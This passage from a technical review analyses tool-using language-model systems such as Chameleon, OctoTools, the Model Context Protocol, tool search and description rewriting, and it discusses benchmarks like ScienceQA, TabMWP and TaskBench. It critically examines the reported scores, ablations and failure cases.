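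This makes Chameleon's tools look weaker than they are. If both systems did as well on the 1,005 questions with unnecessary pictures as on questions with no picture or text, then GPT-4 alone would have got about 50% of the remaining questions right and Chameleon about 63%. This rough estimate suggests that the tools added perhaps 13 points where the picture mattered, and that Chameleon still got more than a third of those questions wrong.

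### A much smaller model that scored higher

In Lu and colleagues' results, one model, MM-CoT Large, scored well above Chameleon on ScienceQA, at 91.68%. It has 738 million weights, less than 1% as many as GPT-3. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, built it by fine-tuning on ScienceQA. The final version of their paper gives its score as 90.45%, still about 4 points above Chameleon's.

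MM-CoT consists of two models with the same design. The first writes an explanation from the question and the picture, and the second uses all three to choose an answer. Both models receive the picture as a grid of numbers from a frozen vision model, without a caption. Layers that Zhang and colleagues trained on ScienceQA combine this grid with each model's internal representation of the text.

Without images, MM-CoT Large scored 83.97%, almost exactly the same as GPT-4 without tools. Adding numerical image features raised MM-CoT's score by 6.5 points, while Chameleon's captioner, text detector, search engine and background facts together raised GPT-4's by 2.6 points.

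Part of the reason is that MM-CoT was trained on 12,726 questions with written explanations. The test questions are of the same kinds, because Lu, Mishra and colleagues split the dataset at random. They also count only 9,122 different questions among the 21,208 in the dataset, so many test questions probably repeat the wording of a training question with another picture or other options. By contrast, the prompt for Chameleon's Solution Generator has only two worked examples.

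The form in which a model receives a picture also matters. When Zhang and colleagues gave their smaller model captions instead of the grid of numbers, with the same training, it scored 79.37% instead of 85.31%, since a caption leaves out much of the picture. MM-CoT's lead over Chameleon fits this pattern. In the final version's figures, MM-CoT Large answered 93.70% of the social science questions correctly and Chameleon 74.13%. Some of those questions ask students to identify countries on a map, which is hard to do from a short caption. On questions with no picture or text, Chameleon scored higher, with 92.13% against 89.48%.

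Zhang and colleagues trained MM-CoT's two models separately, each on explanations and answers from the dataset, and left the vision model frozen. The model that writes explanations never learned from whether the final answer was right, so MM-CoT's lead is not evidence for end-to-end optimisation. The result does show that training on the task, together with a more direct way of passing on the picture, can make up for a very large difference in model size. A test of joint training would train Chameleon's own parts together on the 12,726 questions and compare them with the same parts trained separately and with the frozen originals, but neither group did this.

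MM-CoT's training also generalised poorly to other tasks. Zhang and colleagues tried it without further training on MMMU, another test of reasoning about pictures. It scored 28.7%, compared with 56.8% for GPT-4 with vision.

### What happens without a tool

Lu and colleagues also ran Chameleon with ChatGPT on 500 test questions per task, disabling some of the modules one at a time. Accuracy fell by these amounts, in percentage points.

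| Disabled module | ScienceQA | TabMWP |
|---|---|---|
| Text Detector | −8.4 | – |
| Knowledge Retrieval | −7.8 | −2.2 |
| Bing Search | −7.4 | – |
| Image Captioner | −6.0 | – |
| Program Generator | – | −7.4 |
| Table Verbalizer | – | −0.2 |

The ScienceQA column is hard to reconcile with the rest of the results. Removing a single tool lowers ChatGPT's score by 6 to 8 points, yet all the tools together had raised it by only 1.62. The drop for Bing Search is even harder to explain. ChatGPT called Bing in only 3% of its plans, so removing it can't turn more than 3% of the answers from right to wrong.

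One possible explanation is that Lu and colleagues measured each drop only on questions whose plans included that module. Another is that the 500 questions were not a random sample. According to the code's instructions, users without a Bing key should expect a "slight performance drop", which supports the idea that the effect on the whole test is small. So the table is reasonable evidence that a tool matters for the questions it is used on, but poor evidence of how much it adds to the overall score.

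The TabMWP results are easier to explain. ChatGPT gained 11.25 points there from all its tools together. Removing the Program Generator lowered the score by 7.4 points, which is consistent with the large gain from running programs.

### How ChatGPT and GPT-4 chose

ChatGPT tended to use a tool either very often or hardly at all, which Lu and colleagues attribute to the examples in its prompt. On TabMWP, it called Row Lookup for 47% of problems and Column Lookup for 4%. On ScienceQA, it called Knowledge Retrieval for 72% of questions and Bing Search for 3%, while GPT-4 called them for 81% and 11%.

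GPT-4 also consistently called the Query Generator when it called Bing Search. The tool descriptions recommend both for questions that need specialist knowledge, but don't include any dependency between them. GPT-4 apparently inferred the dependency from what each tool does. ChatGPT often failed to pair them.

Lu and colleagues describe GPT-4's choices as more "objective" and "rational". That may be right, but the frequency with which it chose a tool doesn't show whether the questions needed it. The scores don't show that GPT-4 planned better either, because in the reported runs the same language model wrote the plan and ran all the language-based modules. Chameleon's improvement with GPT-4 could come from better plans, better background facts or better solutions. The code has a separate setting for the planner, so a run with GPT-4 as planner and ChatGPT for everything else would have shown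 whether GPT-4's plans improved the scores.

The plans also varied little. For the 4,241 questions in the ScienceQA test, GPT-4 wrote 11 different plans and ChatGPT wrote 14. GPT-4's plans had 3.4 modules on average, two of which are compulsory. In practice, the planner selected one or two extra sources of information, usually either background knowledge or a web search and rarely both. Plans for TabMWP varied more, with 19 different plans from GPT-4 and 28 from ChatGPT. Most of GPT-4's plans for TabMWP involved either reasoning in words or writing, checking and running a program.

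### Fifty mistakes and six failures

To find out what kinds of error the tools prevent, Lu and colleagues took 50 ScienceQA questions that ChatGPT alone had got wrong and identified one or more causes for each. They counted 32 failures to understand the picture and 37 gaps in knowledge. On the same questions, Chameleon had 10 picture failures and 6 knowledge gaps with ChatGPT, and 19 picture failures and 3 knowledge gaps with GPT-4.

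Those are big reductions, but the choice of questions exaggerates them. ChatGPT had got every question in the sample wrong, so another system could only do better or equally badly. On the full test, tools reduced ChatGPT's errors from 21.69% to 20.07%, a net gain of about 70 questions out of 4,241. If Chameleon corrected ChatGPT's mistakes at close to the rate in the sample, it must also have got many questions wrong that ChatGPT alone had answered correctly, and the sample excludes those questions. It is also unclear why GPT-4 had nearly twice as many failures with pictures as ChatGPT when both had the same captioner and text detector. With 50 questions, the difference may be due to chance or to which tools each model called.

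The paper's appendix describes six failures of Chameleon with GPT-4 that show how an error gets through a chain. In one, the question is whether four pairs of numbers in a table, (4, 15), (19, 18), (11, 10) and (11, 1), form a function. Knowledge Retrieval produced the correct rule, that each first number in a function has only one partner. Since 11 has two, the correct answer is no. But the Program Generator stored the pairs in a Python dictionary, which can hold only one entry for each first number, so (11, 1) replaced (11, 10). The program then found no repeats and returned "yes". The Program Verifier had approved the program because it was valid Python and ran without an error.

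In another failure, Chameleon had to use Oliver's financial record for September to find how much money he had after buying a basketball. Row Lookup worked as described and cut the table down to the basketball's row, which lists an expense of $11.35 and available funds of $151.60, the correct answer. But without the earlier rows, nothing showed whether this was the balance before or after the purchase, and the Solution Generator subtracted the price again to get $140.25.

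In a third case the inventory had no suitable tool. The picture was a food web, a diagram with arrows from each living thing to whatever eats it, and the question was about which organism's matter ends up in the sea cucumber. The Text Detector found the names but not the arrows. GPT-4 made up a connection from the bat star to the sea cucumber and gave that as its answer. (The correct answer was phytoplankton.)

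Web search did not always find the needed information either. When asked about the ecosystem of Death Valley, Chameleon searched for its characteristics and got a passage for tourists about canyons and winter weather. GPT-4 instead relied on the general idea that deserts have few kinds of organisms, which is wrong for Death Valley.

The other two failures were on questions about a kite and a bus timetable. In the kite question, the planner skipped the Text Detector. In the timetable question, the Solution Generator calculated a journey of 2 hours, which was not among the options. That mismatch could have signalled an error, but Chameleon's final answer was the option of 2 hours and 15 minutes instead of the correct 2 hours and 45 minutes.

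Chameleon cannot revise its plan when a module returns something useless, which Lu and colleagues name as a limitation. OctoTools, a later system from Pan Lu and others, chooses its tools one step at a time. Lu and colleagues also note that they tested Chameleon on only two benchmarks, that its performance may depend on the quality of the planner, and that the descriptions of all the modules have to fit into one prompt, which was not a problem with thirteen modules.

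### Where the two benchmarks stand in 2026

Scores on both tests are now close to the maximum. *Science question answering*, a page on the score-tracking website Wizwand, listed a top result of 98.3% on ScienceQA in mid-2026, and 98.2% on the questions with pictures. LLM Stats' *ScienceQA Visual*, another tracker, lists 97.5% for Microsoft's Phi-4-multimodal, a single model that takes in pictures directly. These sites collect results from many places and may mix test conditions, but the scores are so far above Chameleon's 86.54% that this hardly matters.

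High scores on ScienceQA still don't prove that a model can interpret pictures. *Look on Demand* (2026) reports a test of Qwen3-VL-8B, a recent open model, on 232 of the harder picture questions, from grades 8 to 12. With the pictures removed, the model answered 57.33% correctly from the question and options alone, and 68.10% when it also had the hint that comes with each question.

TabMWP no longer requires tools. In *Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents*, Tam, Lin and colleagues (2026) call it "trivially solved" and report a score of 96.8% for step-by-step reasoning without tools. They worked mainly with an open model with 4 billion weights. In 2023, GPT-4 needed to write and run programs to reach that level.

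The tables in TabMWP have fewer than ten rows on average, so a model can read them directly. Tam and colleagues made a harder version with up to 5,000 rows and some irrelevant columns. Models that write and use their own tools step by step did far worse on that version. One with 30 billion weights scored 0.7%, while the researchers' trained systems scored 40.4% with 4 billion weights and 56.7% with 8 billion.

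## How freely can tools be added or replaced through their descriptions?

Adding a tool to HuggingGPT or Chameleon requires no retraining, but the other work involved varies a lot, and much of it is programming.

HuggingGPT comes closest to needing only a description. If someone shares a new object detector with the same inputs and outputs as the existing ones, ChatGPT can choose it based on its model card once it is on the list of models. A new kind of task takes more work, because a developer has to add it to the list of tasks in the planning prompt and make sure the software can run it.

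Chameleon also needs hand-written update functions for every new tool. To let it follow the arrows in the food web, for example, a developer would have to find or write a program that detects arrows, describe it in the planning prompt, and write the functions that update the input and the cache. Those functions, rather than the description, determine the form in which later modules receive the arrows, perhaps as a list of pairs. ChatGPT might also hardly ever call a tool that appears in none of the sample plans, since it seems to rely on them.

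Replacing a tool is usually easier. A better captioner that still takes a picture and returns a sentence can reuse the old one's description and update functions. But if the new captioner can also read maps, the planner has no basis for choosing it for maps until someone adds that ability to the description.

### Tool cards in OctoTools

OctoTools (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) replaces most of this hand-written code with prompts. The paper describes Chameleon as one of the systems that needed "painstaking re-engineering for each new tool". OctoTools also uses frozen models, but each tool comes with a tool card, a description in a standard format. The card gives the tool's name, its input and output types and some sample commands. It can also include advice from the developers. For example, on the image captioner's card they warn that the tool may make mistakes in complex scenes and recommend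 checking its results with other tools.

To answer a question, the planner first reads the cards and writes a rough plan. It then chooses one action at a time. Each action consists of a sub-goal (such as "detect baseballs in the image"), a tool and the information the tool needs. A separate prompt to the language model, the executor's command generator, turns the action into a short Python script, and software runs the script. After every step, another prompt, the verifier, checks whether the results so far are enough to answer the question. If they aren't, the planner chooses another action. Otherwise, a last prompt writes the answer.

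The record of step t is

sₜ = (aₜ, oₜ, rₜ)

where aₜ is the action, oₜ the script and rₜ the result. This format is the same for every tool, so nobody has to write a separate update function for each one, as in Chameleon. Someone still has to write the tool itself and wrap it so that a script can call it.

Leaving the connecting code to a language model seems to have worked. Lu, Chen and colleagues examined 200 wrong answers and found an invalid command in only 1.5% of them. Weak tools contributed to 65%, and poor choices of the next step to 45%. (An answer could have several causes.)

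OctoTools was tested on 16 benchmarks, including picture puzzles, maths, science and medicine, with up to 200 test questions from each. All the systems in this table used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The last four had the same tools and a limit of ten steps and five minutes per question.

| System | Average score (%) |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, direct answer | 49.2 |
| GPT-4o, step by step | 50.8 |
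| OctoTools without external tools | 53.4 |
| AutoGen | 47.9 |
| GPT-Functions | 51.0 |
| LangChain | 51.2 |
| OctoTools with selected tools | 58.5 |

OctoTools scored 9.3 points above GPT-4o's direct answers. Prompting GPT-4o several times, without any external tool, accounted for 4.2 of those points, and the tools added the other 5.1. As with Chameleon, a good part of the improvement came from working in stages.

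How much the tools helped varied widely between tests. On PathCLS, which tests the classification of diseased tissue images, OctoTools scored 37.0% without external tools and 58.2% with them. Its collection includes a classifier made for such images, and the three other frameworks scored between 56.3% and 58.2% with it, so almost any way of calling that tool would have worked about as well. On MedQA, a set of medical questions, OctoTools scored slightly lower with its selected tools (91.5%) than without them (92.8%).

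The other frameworks are common ways of giving a language model tools, but their results show that access to tools does not guarantee better performance. AutoGen scored lower with tools than GPT-4o did without any. External tools made up 67.8% of OctoTools' calls, but only 10.6% of AutoGen's, 10.7% of LangChain's and 23.3% of GPT-Functions'. Part of OctoTools' lead may therefore come from prompts that push the model to use its tools.

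A tool can also stop working. To simulate this, Lu, Chen and colleagues ran OctoTools with a small open model and made tool calls fail at random. On ten tasks the average score fell from 41.4% to 39.8% when 40% of calls failed, and to 35.3% when 60% did. Each failed call returned an explicit error message, which is easier to handle than a plausible wrong answer. The small drop may also mean that this model gained little from its tools even when they worked.

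### Which tools to switch on

Since an extra tool can do harm, Lu, Chen and colleagues look for a good selection for each task. They take 100 questions with known answers and measure the accuracy of the base set, which contains only the general-purpose prompt to the language model. Then they add one tool at a time to this base and measure again. The benefit of tool d is

Δ_d = Acc(D_base ∪ {d}) − Acc(D_base)

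where D_base is the base set and Acc is the share of the 100 questions that the system answers correctly. The final selection is the base set plus every tool with a benefit above zero. With ten optional tools this takes 11 measurements, while trying every combination would take 1,024.

On these questions, OctoTools averaged 53.9% with the base set alone, 57.4% with all tools and 58.9% with the selected ones. Enabling every tool therefore brought 3.5 of the 5 points gained. The remaining 1.5 points may slightly overstate the benefit of selecting tools, because Lu, Chen and colleagues chose them on the same questions. The selected tools did almost as well on the separate test questions (58.5%), which suggests that any overstatement is small. But there is no score for the full collection on those questions, so the test can't confirm that selecting tools is better than using them all.

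A tool's effect on its own may not predict its effect alongside other tools. Suppose that a search engine returns only web addresses, and another tool opens an address and returns the text. Neither improves the score alone, so the method drops both, although together they might answer many questions. Two tools that do nearly the same job may each help alone, but when both are available the planner has to choose between similar cards and may choose badly. A useless tool can also be admitted by chance, because one extra right answer in 100 can be enough. Lu, Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't guarantee the best selection.

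The search also adds work to plug-and-play. A new card is quick to write, but measuring whether the tool helps requires a set of questions with known answers, and the result applies only to the kind of task those questions cover.

### A common format for tools

A tool card works only in OctoTools, so a developer must describe and connect the same tool again to offer it in another system. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) avoids this by providing a common format. Anthropic introduced it in 2024 to connect AI applications with external systems (Granados, 2026, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*).

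In the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a server is a program that offers tools, and a client is the part of an AI application that communicates with it. The client sends a `tools/list` request, and the server returns the definition of each tool. The protocol's specification (2026) includes an example tool named `get_weather`, with a one-line description of its purpose and a schema, which is a formal list of the inputs and their types. Its only input is a piece of text called `location`, which can be a city or a zip code. The client passes the definitions to the language model. When the model chooses a tool, the client sends the server a `tools/call` request and returns the result to the model.

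A company that runs a ticket system can write one Model Context Protocol (MCP) server for it, and any application that supports MCP can then use the system without new connecting code. Tools can also change during use, because the protocol's 2025 specification lets a server notify the client that its list of tools has changed, and the client then fetches the new list. This is much closer to plug-and-play than Chameleon, though the tool's provider still has to do the programming once, instead of every developer who wants to use the tool.

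The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has spread quickly. In July 2026 the Model Context Protocol project (2026) counted close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) put the figure at over 400 million, four times the number at the start of the year. Downloads don't measure the number of users, since automated systems can download the same kit repeatedly.

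The version released that month also relies more on the text interface. Earlier versions let the client and server share a hidden session. Now a server that needs to keep information between calls can return an identifier as text, and the model passes it back in the next call. The project found that this worked better than hidden session data because the model can use the identifier with several tools. Visual ChatGPT's filenames served much the same purpose in 2023.

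A common format doesn't guarantee good descriptions. The Model Context Protocol's 2026 draft lists the description as optional. *From Docs to Descriptions* (2026) examined 10,831 MCP servers and found widespread flaws, including a 73% rate of repeated tool names and thousands of cases where the description gave the wrong meaning for an input or left out what the tool returns. The researchers also made controlled changes to descriptions to see which flaws affect a model's choice of tool. Flaws in explaining what a tool does had the largest effect (11.6%), followed by inaccuracies (8.8%).

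Some collections check their tools before admitting them. *ToolUniverse* (Gao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a library of scientific tools that includes databases, machine learning models and laboratory instruments. The library had grown to more than 2,700 tools by July 2026. All of them share one description format and are called in the same way. Matching the format is easier than making sure a tool's results are correct, since a wrong result in this field may look reasonable. Contributors must supply test cases for typical and unusual inputs, and an expert reviews what the tool returned. One part of the system can write a new tool from a plain-language description, but a person must review that tool too before it joins the library.

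### What long lists cost

Every tool definition takes up room in the prompt. Anthropic's November 2025 post *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* gives approximate figures for five common MCP servers.

| Server | Tools | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 35 | 26,000 |
| Slack | 11 | 21,000 |
| Sentry | 5 | 3,000 |
| Grafana | 5 | 3,000 |
| Splunk | 2 | 2,000 |
| Total | 58 | 55,000 |

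The model has to process all 55,000 tokens before it starts on the user's request. The number of tools is a poor guide to the total, because a Slack tool takes about 1,900 tokens on average and a GitHub tool about 740. Anthropic has seen tool definitions take up 134,000 tokens in its own work.

Space is less of a problem than it was for HuggingGPT in 2023. GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released in March 2026, could take in up to a million tokens. But at its launch price of $2.50 per million input tokens, 55,000 tokens of definitions still cost about 14 cents each time the model reads them, or about 1.4 cents if OpenAI still has the processed text cached from an earlier request. This is one reason the July version of MCP has servers list their tools in a fixed order. Changing the order would change the prompt, and OpenAI couldn't reuse the cached text.

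Claude also gets worse at picking the right tool once it has more than 30 to 50 to choose from, according to *Tool search tool*, a page in Anthropic's current documentation. The 2025 post lists wrong tools and wrong inputs as the most common failures, especially when tools have similar names, such as `notification-send-user` and `notification-send-channel`.

### Loading tools on demand

HuggingGPT dealt with long lists of models by showing ChatGPT only a few popular ones of the right type. Anthropic and OpenAI now let the language model search for tools itself.

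With Anthropic's version, a developer submits the full definitions but marks most of them for later loading. Claude starts with a search tool and perhaps three to five tools it often needs. For a question about the weather in San Francisco, it searches for "weather". Software compares this with the names and descriptions of all the tools and their inputs, then adds the full definitions of the matches to the conversation, five at most by default. Claude then calls one of them as usual. A request can include up to 10,000 tools for later loading. The search adds a step, so Anthropic recommends ordinary loading for fewer than ten tools. A setting that chooses between the two automatically uses a threshold of 10% of the model's context window (the amount of text it can take in).

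OpenAI's version relies more on groups. A developer can put related functions, such as those for customer records, into a "namespace", and the model at first receives only the group's name and description. OpenAI's documentation page *Tool search* recommends fewer than ten functions per group. If a developer instead marks a single function for later loading, the model still receives its name and description at the start and only the details of its inputs later.

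Both companies report large savings in tokens, but only Anthropic reports a gain in accuracy. Anthropic says search cut the tokens used for tool definitions by over 85%. In its internal tests with large tool collections, search raised Claude Opus 4's score from 49% to 74% and the newer Opus 4.5's from 79.5% to 88.1%. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* reports a test on 250 tasks with 36 MCP servers, in which search cut total tokens by 47% and left accuracy unchanged. That total includes the work on the task itself, so the two percentages aren't comparable. The results for accuracy may differ because newer models cope better with long lists of tools and so gain less from short ones. This is only a guess, because the companies used different tests as well as different models.

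Descriptions matter more when a planner relies on search. A planner that reads the whole list may still recognise a badly described tool by its name or inputs, but one that relies on search can't choose a tool the search didn't return. *A Single Rewrite Suffices* (Zhou, Alqudah and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft study that used a public collection of about 16,000 tools, shows how large the effect can be. It measured F1, which combines the share of requests sent to a tool that belonged there with the share of requests belonging to the tool that reached it. F1 was about 91% when the model chose from a fixed list of 3 to 15 candidates, and about 71% when software first had to retrieve 20 candidates from the whole collection. Many of the original descriptions were close to meaningless, so a well-kept collection would probably see a smaller drop.

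The models in these systems also differ somewhat from the frozen, general-purpose planners of 2023, because their general skill at finding and calling tools now comes partly from training. OpenAI recommends grouping tools or using MCP servers partly because it trained its models mainly to search those. Anyone can still add a tool without further training.

### Three texts to improve

A tool's description affects whether the search finds it, whether the model chooses it and whether the model fills in the inputs correctly. In *Verification-Guided Context Optimization for Tool Calling via Hierarchical LLMs-as-editors*, Li, You and colleagues (2025) use a separate text for each step at Amazon, and a language model acting as an editor revises each text in response to errors at that step. If the search confuses a tool for flight status with one for flight routes, the editor rewrites the search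 text to stress how they differ. If the model books a hotel instead of a flight, the editor changes the description used for choosing a tool. If the model writes a departure date in words, the editor adds the required format to the input schema.

In symbols, the aim is to find the documentation D̃ with the highest expected score:

D̃ = argmax_D E[R(M(D, x))]

Here x is a user's request, M is the frozen language model, M(D, x) is the call M writes when given documentation D, and R is the score for that call. The system keeps an edit to D only if the score on a set of test requests goes up. Because only the text changes, this is a modest form of optimisation, and the tools remain plug-and-play.

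Sample calls can be as useful as explanations. In an example from Anthropic, the schema for a tool that creates support tickets requires the due date to be text, which allows both "2024-11-06" and "Nov 6, 2024". It also doesn't specify whether a user's ID is "12345" or "USR-12345". Three sample calls show which formats to use. In Anthropic's internal tests, adding sample calls raised accuracy on complicated inputs from 72% to 90%.

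A tool's description should also cover its output, because models now often call tools from programs, as ViperGPT did. Suppose Claude has to find out which of 20 employees went over their travel budget. Calling the tools one by one would bring more than 2,000 expense items into its prompt. Instead, it can write a Python program that fetches the items, adds them up and returns only the two or three names. Anthropic found that calling tools from programs reduced average token use on complex research tasks from 43,588 to 27,297. But Claude has to write the program before it has seen any expense items, so it relies on the description for their format.

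### A model that rewrites descriptions

Improving descriptions from observed errors means running each new tool many times, which is slow and sometimes impossible (if the tool makes payments, for instance). In *Learning to Rewrite Tool Descriptions for Reliable LLM-Agent Tool Use*, Guo, Dong and colleagues (February 2026) trained a model with 4 billion weights to write descriptions without these runs. Their system, Trace-Free+, trains only this separate model and leaves the planner unchanged.

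To create training data, Guo and colleagues took 991 working tools and generated 2,189 requests for them. A language model first rewrote the original descriptions according to general guidelines, such as specifying which inputs are required. Then an agent (a language model that calls tools in steps) tried the requests, and the researchers used its failures to refine the descriptions again. The small model learns to write these refined descriptions. Early in training, most examples include a summary of the agent's attempts with the tool. Later, most include only the original description and the schema, which is all the model will have for a new tool.

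One of their examples is a tool for Walk Score, a service that rates how walkable a place is.

| Part | Original | After Trace-Free+ |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | "Get Walk Score" | Adds when not to use it, such as for live traffic data |
| `lat`, `lon` | No limits given | Decimal numbers from −90 to 90 and from −180 to 180 |
| `bike`, `transit` | No accepted values given | Only the exact text "1", not "true" or "on" |
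| `format` | "Type of result to return: (movie, series, episode)" | "json" or nothing |

Someone had evidently copied the old entry for `format` from a film database. The small model wrote the new version without calling the tool, which is convenient but risky, because nothing checks that the server rejects "true". Guo and colleagues concede that the model may invent limits for unfamiliar tools, and they do not measure how often it does.

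In the main test, GPT-4.1 chose and called tools that had not appeared in the training set. The table gives the percentage of requests for which it got every step right. The last two columns are for a film database and Spotify, which are unlike the services in the training set.

| Descriptions | Several steps | One step | Films | Spotify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 33.5 | 59.2 | 49.5 | 34.9 |
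| General guidelines only | 41.5 | 61.6 | 58.0 | 45.7 |
| Trained without agent's attempts | 44.1 | 59.0 | 57.7 | 44.7 |
| Trace-Free+ | 44.6 | 60.7 | 74.9 | 49.3 |

For requests with several steps, Trace-Free+ gained 11.1 points over the original descriptions, but rewriting them from general guidelines alone gained 8. For single steps, the guidelines alone did slightly better than Trace-Free+. On tools from the same source as the training set, information from the agent's attempts added only 0.5 points for requests with several steps and 1.7 for single steps. This information made a large difference on the film database, but that is one service with 54 tools and 100 requests, so it may not be typical.

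These scores also slightly overstate how well all the descriptions work. After every step, the test software ran the correct tool even if GPT-4.1 had chosen another, so that one mistake didn't affect the next step. Guo and colleagues removed this help in a further test, where they added up to 150 irrelevant or similar tools to each request. The success rate with Trace-Free+ was then on average 61% higher, in relative terms, than with the original descriptions. The gains were small on a benchmark with only two or three candidate tools per request, where the best model, Gemini 3 Pro, improved by 1.4 points to 86.4%. Good descriptions seem to matter most when there are many tools that a model could confuse.

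Guo and colleagues also fine-tuned a small planner on the training tools. On the film and Spotify tests together, this raised its score only from 54.1% to 55.0%, while the new descriptions raised it to 62.1% without training the planner.

### One rewrite or many

Zhou and colleagues (June 2026) tested descriptions in a working product, Microsoft's assistant for group chats. The assistant has nine "skills", which are tools for jobs like searching the web, finding people and scheduling meetings. A planner compares each request with the tools' descriptions and sends it to one or more tools. In one example, a tool that searches for people and a tool that finds someone's manager had nearly the same description, and the planner sent a request for the manager to the wrong tool.

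In their method, a language model first writes a description from little more than the skill's name. Software then runs the planner on training requests and collects the errors, both requests wrongly sent to the skill and requests that should have gone to it but did not. A language model uses up to five errors of each kind to revise the description, and the cycle repeats up to ten times. In the simpler version, the language model receives all the errors together and revises the description once.

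They replaced one skill's description at a time, left the other eight as people had written them, and ran 372 test requests. This is a fairly direct test of adding one tool to an existing system.

| Description of the replaced skill | Average F1 (%) |
|---|---|
| Written and tuned by people | 79.4 |
| Written from the name, no errors shown | 78.4 |
| One rewrite | 79.2 |
| Up to ten rewrites | 79.2 |

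One rewrite did as well as ten, and both matched the human version within the normal variation between runs, about 0.8 points. An applied scientist needed 120 minutes to tune a description by hand, while the automatic method took 3.8. (Zhou and colleagues timed this for only one skill.)

The result needs careful reading because the differences are so small. Even the first draft was only 1 point behind the human descriptions, so rewriting had little room to improve it. On the public collection of 16,000 tools, where there was more room, one rewrite raised F1 by 4.45 points, ten by 4.65 and thirty by 5.07. Which errors the language model received, and how many, made little difference. Together with Guo and colleagues' results for general guidelines, this is good evidence that the first careful rewrite brings most of the benefit.

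Zhou and colleagues also found a quick way to pick the descriptions worth rewriting, which is to check each tool's starting F1 on the training requests. In the public collection, tools that started below 65% gained 6.3 points on new requests after rewriting, while the others gained only 0.6.

### What a rewrite cannot repair

A description that works well in one list of tools may not work in another. Zhou and colleagues tuned descriptions for a small fixed list and then used them in the search over 16,000 tools. These descriptions improved results there by at most 1 point, compared with up to 4.5 for descriptions tuned for the search itself. First drafts by a language model lowered F1 by about a point in fixed lists but raised it by 1.5 to 2.1 points in the search. A description has to distinguish a tool from the others in its list, so adding a tool can make the existing descriptions less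 effective.

Schemas can also contain errors. Guo and colleagues found that some schemas in their benchmark left out required inputs or included inputs that the server didn't accept, so a call can fail even if the model chooses the right tool and follows the instructions. They had an agent call the tools and correct the schemas before they compared any descriptions. A model that rewrote descriptions from the schema alone would probably have repeated the errors. Rewriting a description also doesn't improve the tool itself, and weak tools were the most common cause of failure in OctoTools.

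Two tools can also have overlapping jobs. In Microsoft's assistant, the skill for internal knowledge can retrieve information about people, as the people search does. The skill that plans backwards from a deadline produces text much like a status report, which another skill handles. Zhou and colleagues argue that no wording can resolve such cases. As evidence, they cite that rewriting the descriptions raised the two skills' F1 on the training requests by 31 and 28 points without a matching gain on the test.

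Their own figures support this only weakly. The assistant's overall score was 1.6 points higher with the rewritten description of the knowledge skill than with the human version, and 0.3 points higher with that of the planning skill. Because the score covers all nine skills, even a large improvement in one would look small. The argument is still reasonable. If a request for a colleague's role fits two skills equally well, a description can only assign it to one by an arbitrary rule, and the planner may not apply that rule consistently. Zhou and colleagues recommend redrawing the boundaries between such skills or adding fixed rules that send certain requests to one of them.

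## How reliably do language models plan and carry out such chains?

A clear description helps a language model choose the right tool, but a chain also needs the right links between tools and the right inputs for each one. Researchers can test whether a model gets these right by comparing its written plan with a reference plan, which takes few resources because no tool has to run. They can also run the tools and check the result.

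### Writing requests backwards from plans

The HuggingGPT team's first planning test checked only the kinds of task in a plan. The team then built a larger and more detailed test, *TaskBench* (Shen, Song and colleagues, 2023), by starting with plans and having GPT-4 write a request to match each one.

TaskBench starts with a tool graph, G = (T, D), where T is a set of tools and D is a set of dependencies. The pair (a, b) in D means that tool a depends on tool b. The benchmark uses three of these graphs. One has 23 kinds of Hugging Face model and 225 links, and another has 40 multimedia tools and 449 links. In both, a link means that one tool's output is the right type of input for the other, as when a captioner returns text that a translator can use. The third graph has 40 everyday services, such as shopping and travel booking, and 1,560 links (40 × 39), so every service is linked to every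 other. A link in this graph only means that one call comes after another.

Software then samples a piece of a graph, with one to ten tools. The piece can be a single node, a chain, or a branching graph in which a tool may need the outputs of several others. The researchers aimed for a 3:7:8 ratio of single nodes, chains and branching graphs.

GPT-4 receives the sampled tools and links and writes a request that needs all of them, along with the steps in words and the finished plan with its inputs. Shen and colleagues call this "back-instruct". GPT-4 then reviews its own work in the role of a strict teacher, and a separate program checks that the plan has the same tools and links as the sample. About 61% of the samples (17,331) remained after these checks and a round of human revision.

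This method gives control over the size and shape of each plan, but the requests can be artificial. In one, the user wants to download an audio file from a web address, reduce the background noise, add reverb and combine the result with a second file, example.wav. The request lists its four steps in order, so the planner has little to work out.

The reference plans also contain mistakes. Shen and colleagues examined 148 samples and found errors in 18. In one, the request is to find articles on climate change, analyse their sentiment and translate any that aren't in English. The reference plan sends the translator the output of the sentiment analysis instead of the articles, so a planner that translated the articles would lose points.

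### Choosing tools is easier than connecting them

TaskBench separately scores how well a model breaks a task into steps, chooses tools and fills in their inputs. It scores the steps with ROUGE, which measures how many words and phrases they share with reference steps. This is a weak measure because good steps can be worded differently. On tasks involving everyday services, Code Llama, an open model with 13 billion parameters, had a higher ROUGE score than GPT-4 (89.86 against 85.07), but GPT-4 was clearly better at choosing and linking the tools.

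The score for tools is

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

where P is the share of the planner's tools that are in the reference plan, and R is the share of the reference tools that the planner included. The score for links works the same way, and a link counts only if both ends are right. For inputs there are two F1 scores, one for naming the inputs each tool needs and a stricter one for also giving them the right values. These are the results for the Hugging Face tools, with models from 2023 and 2024.

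| Planner | Tools | Links | Input names | Names and values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 81.54 | 54.70 | 77.31 | 60.86 |
| Gemini Pro | 76.62 | 43.50 | 67.12 | 48.54 |
| GPT-3.5 | 69.49 | 33.36 | 55.88 | 36.32 |
| Mistral-7b | 65.96 | 21.91 | 42.41 | 23.40 |
| Llama-2-13b | 48.47 | 7.30 | 28.34 | 11.85 |

GPT-4 scored 27 points lower on connecting tools than on naming them, GPT-3.5 scored 36 points lower and Mistral 44. Mistral named the tools almost as well as GPT-3.5 but was much worse at connecting them.

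The audio request shows why the later stages matter. GPT-4 planned it correctly. GPT-3.5 left out the downloader and gave the web address to the noise reducer, which might work if that tool accepts web addresses. Code Llama also left out the downloader, but it cleaned up example.wav, the file the user wanted to add at the end, and combined the result with another version of the same file. Both faulty plans contain the same three of the four tools, so both would get a tool F1 of 0.86. One can tell only from the tools' inputs that Code Llama never used the recording the user wanted to edit.

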